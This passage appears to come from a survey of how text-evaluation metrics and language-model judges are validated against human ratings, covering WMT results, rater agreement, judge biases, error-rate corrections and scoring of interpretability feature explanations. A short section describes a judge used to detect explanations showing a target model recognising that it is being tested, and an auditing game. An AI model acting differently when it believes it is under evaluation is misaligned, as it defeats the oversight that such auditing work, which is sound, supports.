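A correlation means little without a confidence interval. If a study finds a correlation of 0.5 across 50 independent texts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. For the same correlation across only 16 systems, it runs from about 0 to 0.80. Collecting more texts from those 16 systems makes each system's average score more precise, but the sample size for the correlation is still 16.

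A difference between two systems' metric scores can also be statistically significant and still mean little to people. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a lead of 0.87 BLEU points had an 80% chance of being significant on BLEU itself, but that the lead had to reach 3.0 points for an 80% chance of a significant difference in human ratings. Many papers have reported gains between those two figures.

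### Ties

Annotators often give two translations the same score, for example because both are perfect. A metric that outputs many decimal places almost never does. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag argued in 2023 that a tie should count as a prediction in its own right, which is correct when the annotators also tied:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \text{pairs tied by both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

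One way to be fair to metrics with fine-grained scores is to treat any difference smaller than a threshold as a tie, and to choose the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. Suppose that annotators give three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.81, 0.80 and 0.55. Without a threshold, the metric gets two of the three pairs right, because it scores the first two translations differently when the annotators scored them the same. A threshold of 0.02 makes that pair a tie, so the metric gets all three right.

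The threshold can create ties but can't break them, so a language model that grades all three translations 90 gets one pair in three right, whatever the threshold. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses a stricter test that counts every tie as an error. This suits its data because each pair contains one correct and one incorrect translation.

### Who does the rating

A test of a metric against human ratings is only as reliable as the ratings. Until 2015, annotators for the machine translation conference WMT ranked translations against each other. From 2016 they mostly used direct assessment, in which a rater, often a crowdworker, gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a slower method, a professional translator marks the type and severity of each error, and a formula converts the marks into a score. A minor error usually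 subtracts 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

In 2021, Freitag and colleagues tested how much the choice of human evaluation matters by having professional translators apply MQM to the leading English–German and Chinese–English systems from WMT 2020, with the whole document in view. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowdworkers' ranking. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output, which the crowdworkers had not. Some embedding-based metrics even agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did. Earlier meta-evaluations had therefore sometimes marked a metric down for penalising errors that the human raters had missed.

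WMT's newer protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), combines the two approaches. Annotators mark error spans without classifying them, then set a slider on which 0% means "broken", 33% "flawed", 66% "good" and 100% "perfect". WMT (2026) later showed annotators three translations of the same source at once so they could compare them directly.

SummEval (Fabbri et al., 2021) collected human ratings of 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 models from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. At first, the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowdworkers did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowdworkers. After the experts reconsidered the summaries on which they had differed most,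 their alpha rose to 0.71. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was close to zero, so the crowdworkers' agreement with one another was no evidence that they were right.

Even qualified raters disagree a great deal about individual texts. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. English translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them to produce a gold standard. On pairs of translations of the same source, the annotators agreed with the gold standard only 54.7% of the time on average, and the best annotator agreed 61.3% of the time, even though their own scores had gone into it. When annotators disagree this much, a metric's segment-level agreement with any one of them will look poor even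 if the metric is excellent. The usual remedy is to average several annotators' scores for each text.

### Several references for one text

Some of the disagreement between metrics and people comes from having only one reference, as when there are two good reasons why a girl is happy and the reference gives only one. Researchers can collect several references and take either the highest score or the mean. The highest score suits BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, because a good text needs to match only one acceptable answer. The mean measures how well a text represents the whole set of references.

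Extra references also make accidental matches more likely. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used the replies to 11,528 Reddit questions as references, with a median of 14 replies per question. They scored answers from five language models, then scored them again after pairing each question with an answer to a different question. They took each answer's highest score across the replies. BLEU-1 was 21–23% for the real answers and about 17% for the mismatched ones. BERTScore was 85–87% for the real answers, only 1 to 3 points higher than for the mismatched ones.

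A metric can pass this control and still give different models nearly the same scores. Krishnappa and colleagues measured gaps between scores as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Cosine similarity easily separated real answers from mismatched ones, with *d* of about 2, but the largest gap between any two models was below 0.1. BERTScore's precision seemed to separate the models better, with a gap of up to 0.63, but most of that came from answer length, and correcting for length reduced it to 0.09. The five models may have been about equally good, so the result doesn't show that cosine similarity ranks models badly. Three language-model judges also found little difference between them.

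### Sentinel metrics

Mismatched answers show what a metric scores when the content is wrong. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues devised a complementary check, which shows how well a metric can do in a meta-evaluation without the information the task requires. They trained models, called sentinel metrics, to predict human ratings from incomplete input. One sentinel receives only the source text and another receives only the translation, so neither has the information needed to determine whether the translation is accurate.

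The source-only sentinel exposes a flaw in pooling. Hard sentences tend to get bad translations, so a model that detects hard sentences can predict ratings across a mixed set without using the translations. Perrella and colleagues therefore recommended comparing translations only with other translations of the same source. The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a source the same score, so it cannot rank them.

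Under this rule, which WMT adopted, the source-only sentinel had a segment-level accuracy of 0.193 in 2025 across the 14 language pairs with references. The sentinel ties every pair of translations, so its accuracy is the share of pairs on which the annotators tied. A metric that assigned random scores without ties would order half of the remaining pairs correctly, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.40.

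The translation-only sentinel is harder to dismiss, because its segment-level accuracy was 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489 and the 0.484 of COMETKiwi22, a trained metric that reads the source. The sentinels come behind the leading metrics in the overall table, and Lavie and colleagues write that they rank low throughout. But people can often recognise a bad translation without reading the original, because it is clumsy or in the wrong language. An accuracy of 0.49 therefore doesn't show that a metric compares the translation with the source at all.

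### The WMT results for 2025 and 2026

The table shows how well selected metrics agree with human ratings. BERTScore and COMET22 (a version of COMET) work as described in the previous section. ChrF counts matching runs of characters, spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and YiSi-1 compares embeddings while giving more weight to rarer words. GEMBA-v2 and TASER-Ref prompt OpenAI models to evaluate the translation. The 2026 figures cover eight language pairs and come from the WMT26 findings, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*.

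| Metric | Reads a reference | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| TASER-Ref | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| GEMBA-v2 | no | 0.811 | 0.533 | – | – |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 | – | – |
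| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | yes | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Translation-only sentinel | no | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Source-only sentinel | no | 0.509 | 0.193 | – | – |

The system-level columns use SPA. The segment-level columns are not comparable, because WMT replaced the accuracy measure with a correlation in 2026. For pairs of translations from the same annotation screen, the new measure correlates the metric's score differences with the annotator's.

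In 2025, language models were best at ranking systems, but YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore beat them on individual segments. This surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had led in recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder source texts, longer and fewer segments, and a wider range of languages may have contributed.

Ties probably explain part of the difference between segment-level and system-level results. Claude 4's segment-level accuracy of 0.352 is below the 0.40 that random scores would get, yet its system-level agreement is among the highest. It probably gave many translations the same round number, since it is hard to see how else a grader could do worse than chance on segments and very well on their averages. In 2026, under a measure that doesn't count ties in this way, language models led at both levels, well ahead of chrF. The models had also improved, so it is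 difficult to tell how much of the change came from the new measure.

The subtitle of the 2025 findings includes the claim that "references still help", and the results of metrics submitted both with and without a reference support it. TASER averaged 0.698 over both levels with a reference and 0.666 without one, and MetricX-25, a fine-tuned model from Google, averaged 0.633 and 0.602. A poor reference can reduce agreement with human judgement by more than a good one improves it. In three language pairs where annotators ranked the human reference below several machine translations, the system-level agreement of YiSi-1 was 0.163 lower than in five pairs where the reference came first. The drop was 0.152 for ChrF and 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which uses no reference.

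By 2026, references had become much less important. WMT had replaced translations that people wrote from scratch with machine output that people had edited or software had selected. The highest-ranked official submission, Gemini 3.6 Flash, used no reference.

A metric can agree well with human judgement on average and still miss some obvious failures that users would most want it to catch. Several systems in 2025 translated into the wrong dialect or script, such as writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100, using each metric's best possible threshold. For English–Serbian, a second human annotator had an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, BERTScore 50% and chrF 17%. TASER without a reference had only 23%, although it was near the top of the system-level ranking.

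Other test sets from the same year showed that metrics accept fluent but irrelevant content and correlate poorly with human ratings for languages with little training data. A metric that agrees with human ratings on one kind of text may not agree with them on another. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues) points out that most translation metrics are developed on WMT data, so their robustness in other domains is unclear. WMT's organisers also warn developers against evaluating a system with a metric used to train it.

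### What carries over to interpretability

Some features are easy to describe, such as one that is active only on the word "Tuesday", and any reasonable label for such a feature will satisfy a rater and score well on a metric. If a study pools these features with obscure ones, the metric and the rater will agree simply because both score easy features higher. The remedy is to compare several explanations of the same feature or activation, as Perrella and colleagues recommended for translation.

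It also matters whether a metric agrees with human judgement on whole systems or on single explanations. A researcher choosing between two explainer models can average over thousands of features, so a noisy metric may be good enough. Someone auditing a model often has one explanation of one activation and needs to know whether to believe it, which requires segment-level accuracy. In machine translation, this has been much harder to achieve than system-level accuracy. System-level evidence is also scarcer in interpretability, because a typical paper compares only a handful of explainers, while WMT compares roughly 20 translation systems per language pair.

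The human ratings carry over much less well. WMT illustrates its tasks with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" The translation is fluent, but anyone who knows both languages can see that it names the wrong language and the wrong speaker. People rating an explanation can't check it against the activation this way. They have only indirect evidence, usually the prompt or a set of passages where the feature is active, so they can judge only whether the explanation is plausible or fits that evidence.

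A metric that agreed perfectly with human raters would also repeat their mistakes. If the ten passages on which a feature is most active all mention capital cities, raters who see only those passages will approve of the label "capital cities", even if the feature is also active, more weakly, on "Sydney" and "Chicago". Raters who see only the prompt might likewise reject "rabbit" in the explanation of the carrot couplet.

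In Freitag and colleagues' study, crowdworkers could read the translations but missed enough errors to produce the wrong ranking. Researchers discovered this only because professional translators could check the translations. Nobody can check activations that way, so similar mistakes in rating explanations could go unnoticed. High agreement with human raters is therefore evidence that a score tracks plausibility, but only indirect evidence that it tracks faithfulness.

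### Human ratings of feature explanations

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI compared the simulation score with human preferences for explanations of GPT-2's neurons. Labellers saw the text excerpts that the researchers used for scoring, with the true activations shown in colour, and rated and ranked five explanations of each neuron. They tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently as the gap in scores widened.

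The study compared explanations of the same neuron, so easy neurons could not inflate the agreement. The excerpts included randomly chosen text as well as the strongest activations, which makes an overly broad label easier to notice. But the human ratings and the simulation scores were based on the same excerpts, so their agreement shows only that the score reflects how well an explanation fits those excerpts, not whether the explanation holds for other text.

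The researchers also had to make the explanations more varied than usual, because GPT-4 tended to produce nearly identical ones. The labellers therefore compared explanations that differed more than those a user would normally choose between. Since agreement weakened as the gap in scores narrowed, the result offers less support for using the score to choose between two similar explanations.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to using explanations to measure how interpretable a feature is. A low score might mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explainer wrote a poor explanation, or that the evaluating model misused a good one. They adapted existing methods to work without explanations and compared the resulting scores with human evaluations on similar tasks. In one task, the evaluator sees several passages in which a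 feature is active and one in which it is not, and has to find the odd one out.

In a task like this, the recorded activations determine the correct answer, so a person misled by a plausible pattern gets the answer wrong, whereas a person misled by a plausible label on a rating scale gives it a high rating. Researchers can test a label the same way by asking people to read it and predict which new passages will activate the feature. Their accuracy measures how useful the label is to a human reader, and comparing it with a language model's accuracy on the same passages shows whether the model is a fair substitute for that reader.

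## Using a language model as the judge

A judge is a language model that grades a text. It tolerates paraphrase better than metrics based on word counts and costs much less than human raters. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found judges in less than 1% of papers on text generation before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation at 43%. Researchers still need to test a judge against human judgement, as they would any other metric.

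### Four designs

Judges differ in their inputs and the questions they answer. Their inputs are text rather than activations, so a grade can only reflect how an explanation relates to other text.

When the judge has a reference, it rates how similar two texts are, as in the study of feature labels by Li and colleagues. They ask the judge whether the label accurately describes when the feature activates, but they give it no passages or activations, so it can only compare the two labels. Their prompt is also lenient, with instructions to choose 5 out of 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. Its example of a 5 pairs "mentions of Shakespeare's plays" with "references to works by Shakespeare". Someone using the label about plays would wrongly predict no activity on the sonnets, so a label can be somewhat too narrow and still get a perfect score.

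A yes/no judge decides whether a particular concept appears in an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to detect explanations in which the target model seemed to recognise a test. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the whole transcript if the judge returned a yes for any of the 50 explanations. The main difficulty was separating explanations that refer to a test of the model from those that only describe the task's format. For example, "This is a safety evaluation context" counts as a yes, but "Indian chemistry exam format" does not. The judge checks whether an explanation mentions the concept, not whether the mention is true, so a confabulated mention also counts as a yes.

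The any-of-50 rule magnifies small error rates. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of explanations, with independent errors, the rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of transcripts that contain no real mention. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The judge's false-positive rate per explanation on such transcripts must therefore be much lower than 1%.

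A rubric judge receives a list of criteria and usually some material to apply them to. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) gave the judge a statistics question, a correct solution and another model's solution, and asked for marks from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. Activations have no correct solution to compare against, so a judge of an activation's explanation typically gets the surrounding context and grades how well the explanation fits it. AObench, the benchmark for activation oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), has separate scores for whether an answer is obviously wrong and whether it is specific. With only the score for errors, an oracle could do well by always answering that the model is "thinking about a problem".

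In a pairwise choice, the judge receives two explanations and picks the better one. It then doesn't matter whether the judge is generally harsh or lenient, and the comparison can separate two explanations that would both get 4 out of 5. The result is a win rate, and Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this is different from the share of texts that are correct. An explainer can win 90% of its comparisons with mostly false explanations if its rival's are worse.

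### How interpretability researchers checked their judges

Two of the NLA paper's authors graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement with the yes/no judge. This is the strongest check among these studies, but it covers a narrow question that a careful reader can usually answer from the explanation alone.

Li and colleagues report 81.25% agreement between their similarity judge and a human annotator, but this figure includes partial credit. The annotator compared 100 pairs of predicted labels against reference labels and chose the better prediction in each pair or called them equal. The annotator and the judge agreed exactly on 64 pairs and had opposite preferences on only 3. In most of the other 33, one preferred a prediction and the other rated the two equal, and the researchers counted these as 0.75 or 0.5 of an agreement when the judge's two ratings were close. The small number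 of reversals is reassuring, but the annotator also worked from the reference labels, so the test shows that the judge can compare labels, not that the labels fit the features.

For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the investigators' final reports. A report passes if it establishes that the target model knows of its own biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers adapted an older rubric, adding a clause to credit evidence from the model's internals, which the original had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but an NLA provides exactly this kind of evidence, so the rubric's wording can affect which tool appears better. Two authors then graded 22 reports by hand, revised the rubric until the judge's grades matched theirs, and froze it before grading all the runs.

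Freezing the rubric stops anyone from adjusting it later to favour a tool. But the match on those 22 reports doesn't show how often the judge would agree with people on new reports, because the rubric was revised until it matched. Suppose that ten versions of a rubric each agree with people 80% of the time in the long run, with independent errors. The best of the ten would be expected to agree on about 92% of the 22 reports, with the excess over 80% due to luck. Real versions of a rubric share many of their errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Tuning on one set of reports and measuring agreement on another avoids the problem. The second set also has to be large, since even 22 matches out of 22 on new reports would be compatible with a true agreement rate of 85%.

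Bauer and colleagues had more trouble with their judge. They wanted to use its verdicts to train an activation oracle, but found it hard to get a judge to label the oracle's answers correctly as good or bad, even with an explicit rubric. They warn that judges are noisy on open-ended answers and that several of their scores depend on how the prompt is worded. They advise researchers to read samples of the output themselves. This is compatible with the 97% figure, because deciding whether a text mentions a test is much easier than deciding whether an answer is good.

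### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement, like plain accuracy, is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose that people and a judge both check 100 explanations for a mention of deception, with these results:

| | People say yes | People say no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Judge says no | 3 | 93 |

The judge agrees with the correct labels on 95 of 100 explanations, but it found only two of the five real mentions, and two of its four yes answers were wrong. A judge that always answered no would also have 95% agreement.

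Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected when each rater gives the same number of yes and no answers as before, but at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The judge outputs yes 4% of the time and people answer yes 5% of the time, so *Pₑ* is 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.95, or 0.914. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.914)/(1 − 0.914), or 0.42. For the judge that always outputs no, *Pₑ* is 0.95 and kappa is 0.

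The 97% agreement in the NLA paper could therefore correspond to different values of kappa. If the human and judge answers were each "yes" for half of the explanations, kappa would be 0.94. If they were each "yes" for only 5%, it would be 0.68. For the similarity judge, exact agreement on 64 of 100 pairs gives a kappa of 0.46 if the annotator and the judge each used the three possible answers equally often.

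Kappa is also useful for graded scores, because a judge that is consistently too harsh can still correlate perfectly with people. If people give three answers 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the judge gives them 0.5, 0 and 0, the correlation is perfect, although they never agree. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions with known solutions. The scores of 36 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those judges also had a kappa close to or above the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. The best judge had a kappa of 0.813. These judges had a correct answer to compare with, so results for explanations of activations are likely to be worse.

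### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Researchers often use a judge to estimate a rate, such as the share of explanations that mention a test. Even a fairly accurate judge can get this badly wrong. Its sensitivity *q₁* is its recall, and its specificity *q₀* is the probability that it says no when the right answer is no. If the true rate is *θ*, the judge says yes at the rate

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

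The first term covers correct yes answers and the second covers false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for *θ*, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and marks 40% of explanations as containing the concept. The true rate is then (0.4 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Out of 1,000 explanations, about 286 contain the concept, and the judge correctly marks 257 of them. It also wrongly marks 143 of the other 714, for a total of 400.

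*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a judge overestimates or underestimates a rate depends on the true rate. This judge overestimates true rates below two thirds and underestimates those above. The error is largest for rare concepts. If only 5% of explanations contain the concept, the judge marks 23.5% as containing it, and most of those are false positives.

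The correction needs estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from explanations that people have also labelled, and those estimates add uncertainty of their own. If *n* is the number of explanations that only the judge graded, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers that people labelled yes and no, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

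With 1,000 explanations and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval around 29% runs from about 19% to 38%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labeling more explanations without the concept would narrow the interval more than running the judge on more explanations. Lee and colleagues provide a procedure that uses a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the labels.

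*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether items from two reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Even with these low error rates, the correction matters when similar pairs are rare. If such a judge called 5% of pairs similar, the true rate would be about 2%. The study used the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs and acknowledges the assumption that they are constant.

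That assumption can fail when researchers compare two systems. Fiedler measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.18 when it judged answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models can then make the better one appear worse with high confidence. On maths questions the judge's two scores were 0.67 and 0.64, and sharing error rates was much safer. Someone comparing an NLA with an activation oracle should therefore have people label a sample of explanations from each tool.

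### Biases

Judges tend to prefer whichever text comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, presented pairs of responses in both orders and found this bias for every criterion and language it tested. When asked which response was more truthful, judges gave consistent verdicts only 61.9% of the time. They chose whichever response was shown first both times in 13.1% of comparisons, and whichever was shown second both times in 2.4%. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

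Some judges also favour longer responses. A longer response may be better, so *PRIMEAPE* compared the judges' preference for longer responses with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured them by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. A judge comparing a five-word feature label with four or five passages from an NLA may therefore choose the longer text even if its extra claims are false.

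Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs, is harder to measure because a good judge may also be a good writer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer 1.5 on average and other judges rank it 2.3, the difference of 0.8 is evidence of self-preference, however good the answer is. The study first subtracts the effect of the answer's position in the list. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that the preference can extend to related models, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that labels showing who wrote a text can also bias a judge.

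Anthropic's NLAs learn their initial style from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models then judge the results. If these judges gave higher scores to text from related models, it would make little difference in the auditing game, because the same Claude model wrote the reports with every set of tools. It could matter more in a comparison with a verbalizer from another model family.

A judge can also be biased against interpretations that go beyond the literal wording of a text, which matters here because explanations are supposed to go beyond the wording of the prompt. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks in interviews with teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them, and people rated 60 of them. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot",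 and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because it added information the speaker had not explicitly stated. Another interpretation stayed close to the speaker's words but added little. People gave it 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

The same judge gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score for coherence, which made that criterion almost useless for single texts. The judge picked out the same two weakest models as the human raters, although one of those models often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to notice. The researchers recommend using such judges to eliminate poor models and letting people choose among the better ones.

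### Comparison with older metrics

Despite these problems, judges often agree with people much better than BLEU or BERTScore does. Nagarkar and colleagues compared scores from several metrics with human marks for five models' solutions to 50 statistics problems. The table gives each metric's Kendall correlation with the overall human mark. SBERT is the cosine similarity of Sentence-BERT embeddings.

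| Metric | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.022 |
| SBERT | 0.082 |
| BLEU | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B as judge | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral as judge | 0.482 |
| Fine-tuned Llama as judge | 0.536 |

The DeepSeek model wrote the best solutions of the five but was the worst of the three judges, so a model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at grading it. It also scored wrong answers too highly. For a problem about a gambler whose chance of winning was 0.25, one solution set up the calculation incorrectly and got 0.0519. The judge labelled it "mostly correct" and gave it 3.5 out of 5 on all three criteria. The Mistral and Llama judges' scores had a correlation of 0.85, so averaging them would leave most of their shared errors in place. All three judges are small models, and the WMT results suggest that larger, newer ones do considerably better.

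Researchers often use a language model as a judge without checking it against human judgement. Yang and colleagues found 679 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 that used such a judge, and only 254 (37%) compared it with human judgement. Another 179 had both a judge and human ratings but did not compare them, although in about three quarters of these the model and the humans rated at least one of the same criteria. Language models extracted these counts, and their answers on whether a paper contained such a comparison matched those of human readers 88.9% of the time.

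In papers that compared judges with people, the two agreed moderately well on overall quality but much less on specific criteria. Median correlations for fluency and coherence were about 0.4 or lower and varied widely between studies. A judge that has passed a test on overall quality therefore needs a separate test before researchers use it to grade a specific criterion, such as whether an explanation is too broad.

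## Predicting a feature's activity from its description

Researchers can test a label such as "city names" by checking how well it predicts where a feature is active. They give the label and some text to a language model, called the scorer, and ask it where the feature is active. The scorer reads only text, as a judge does, but researchers check its answers against the target model's recorded activations.

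### Simulation

OpenAI introduced the simulation score to evaluate its labels for GPT-2's neurons. The scorer uses a neuron's label to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token of several passages. OpenAI's code then pools the tokens from all passages and computes a single Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*).

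Suppose a feature is active on plural animal names. The table shows its activations on a five-token sentence and the predictions a scorer might make from two labels.

| Token | True activation | Predicted from "plural animal names" | Predicted from "plural nouns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cats | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| past | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| houses | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.98** | **0.66** |

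The correct label scores 0.98 even though the scorer predicted the same strength for both animals. Finding the right tokens matters much more than predicting their exact strength, because the feature is inactive on most tokens. The label "plural nouns" scores lower only because of "houses". If the sentence ended in "midnight" instead, the two labels would produce the same predictions and both would score 0.98.

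OpenAI scored each neuron on ten passages, five containing its strongest activations and five chosen at random. This top-and-random sampling guarantees that the neuron is active somewhere in the sample, which ten random passages often would not. Most scores were low. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. OpenAI also adjusted directions in activation space to fit their labels better, and these averaged 0.718. Some low scores therefore probably come from neurons that no short label could describe, although the evidence is weaker because the adjustment optimised the score itself.

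### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. A sparse autoencoder's features are so rarely active that predicting a typical strength when a feature is active and zero otherwise would capture most of the variation.

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five whole excerpts. It returns a 1 for each excerpt if it predicts that the feature is active anywhere in it, and a 0 otherwise. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on active and inactive excerpts.

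Here is an example with ten short excerpts, the same feature and the label "plural nouns".

| Excerpt | Feature active? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| the horses had bolted | yes | yes |
| feeding ducks at dusk | yes | yes |
| wolves returned in spring | yes | yes |
| a shelter for stray cats | yes | yes |
| bees swarmed overhead | yes | yes |
| rain is likely by noon | no | no |
| she plays the cello | no | no |
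| prices rose again | no | yes |
| the lease ends in March | no | no |
| he parked outside | no | no |

The scorer is right about all five active excerpts and four of the five inactive ones, so the label scores 0.90. Paulo and colleagues use 200 excerpts per feature in their main comparisons. The feature is inactive in 100 of them, and the other 100 are ten from each tenth of its activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

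Fuzzing marks some of the tokens, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the label. In "a shelter for stray cats", the right answer is yes if "cats" is marked and no if "shelter" is marked. The label "plural nouns" leads to the right answer both times, and would fail only if the marks fell on a plural noun that isn't an animal. The marks can also reveal the answer, since Chen found that a rule that ignores the label can do well on some stored fuzzing tests.

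### Surprisal and embedding scoring

Surprisal scoring does not ask the scorer a question. It measures how much the label helps a language model to predict an excerpt. For an excerpt *x*, a label *z* and a fixed placeholder *z₀* ("Various unrelated sentences"), the label's information value is

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

If "bees swarmed overhead" has a log-probability of −31 after the label and −34 after the placeholder, its value is the difference, 3. A good label should give active excerpts higher values than inactive ones. The surprisal score is the AUC, which measures how well these values separate the two groups.

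Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. An encoder with 400 million parameters turns the label and each excerpt into vectors, and their cosine similarity replaces the information value. The score is again the AUC. An encoder with 7 billion parameters did not give significantly higher scores.

### Cost and agreement

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring each feature on 100 excerpts. Costs are in dollars per 100,000 features, at the prices of the time.

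| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18,700 | 219,100 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | 3,600 | 31,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 676 | 6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 588 | 5,500 |

Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 input tokens per feature and costs about $50 per 100,000 features. Simulating all tokens at once saves most of the cost of simulation, but it requires the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not offer. Surprisal scoring also requires these probabilities, as well as two passes over each excerpt.

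The cheaper methods are not just approximations of simulation. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels with all five methods and got these Spearman correlations:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation agrees well with fuzzing because both depend on which token is active, as does embedding with surprisal scoring, since both depend on what the whole excerpt is about. Detection falls between the two pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from weak scorers. On a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation between simulation and detection from 0.31 to 0.38.

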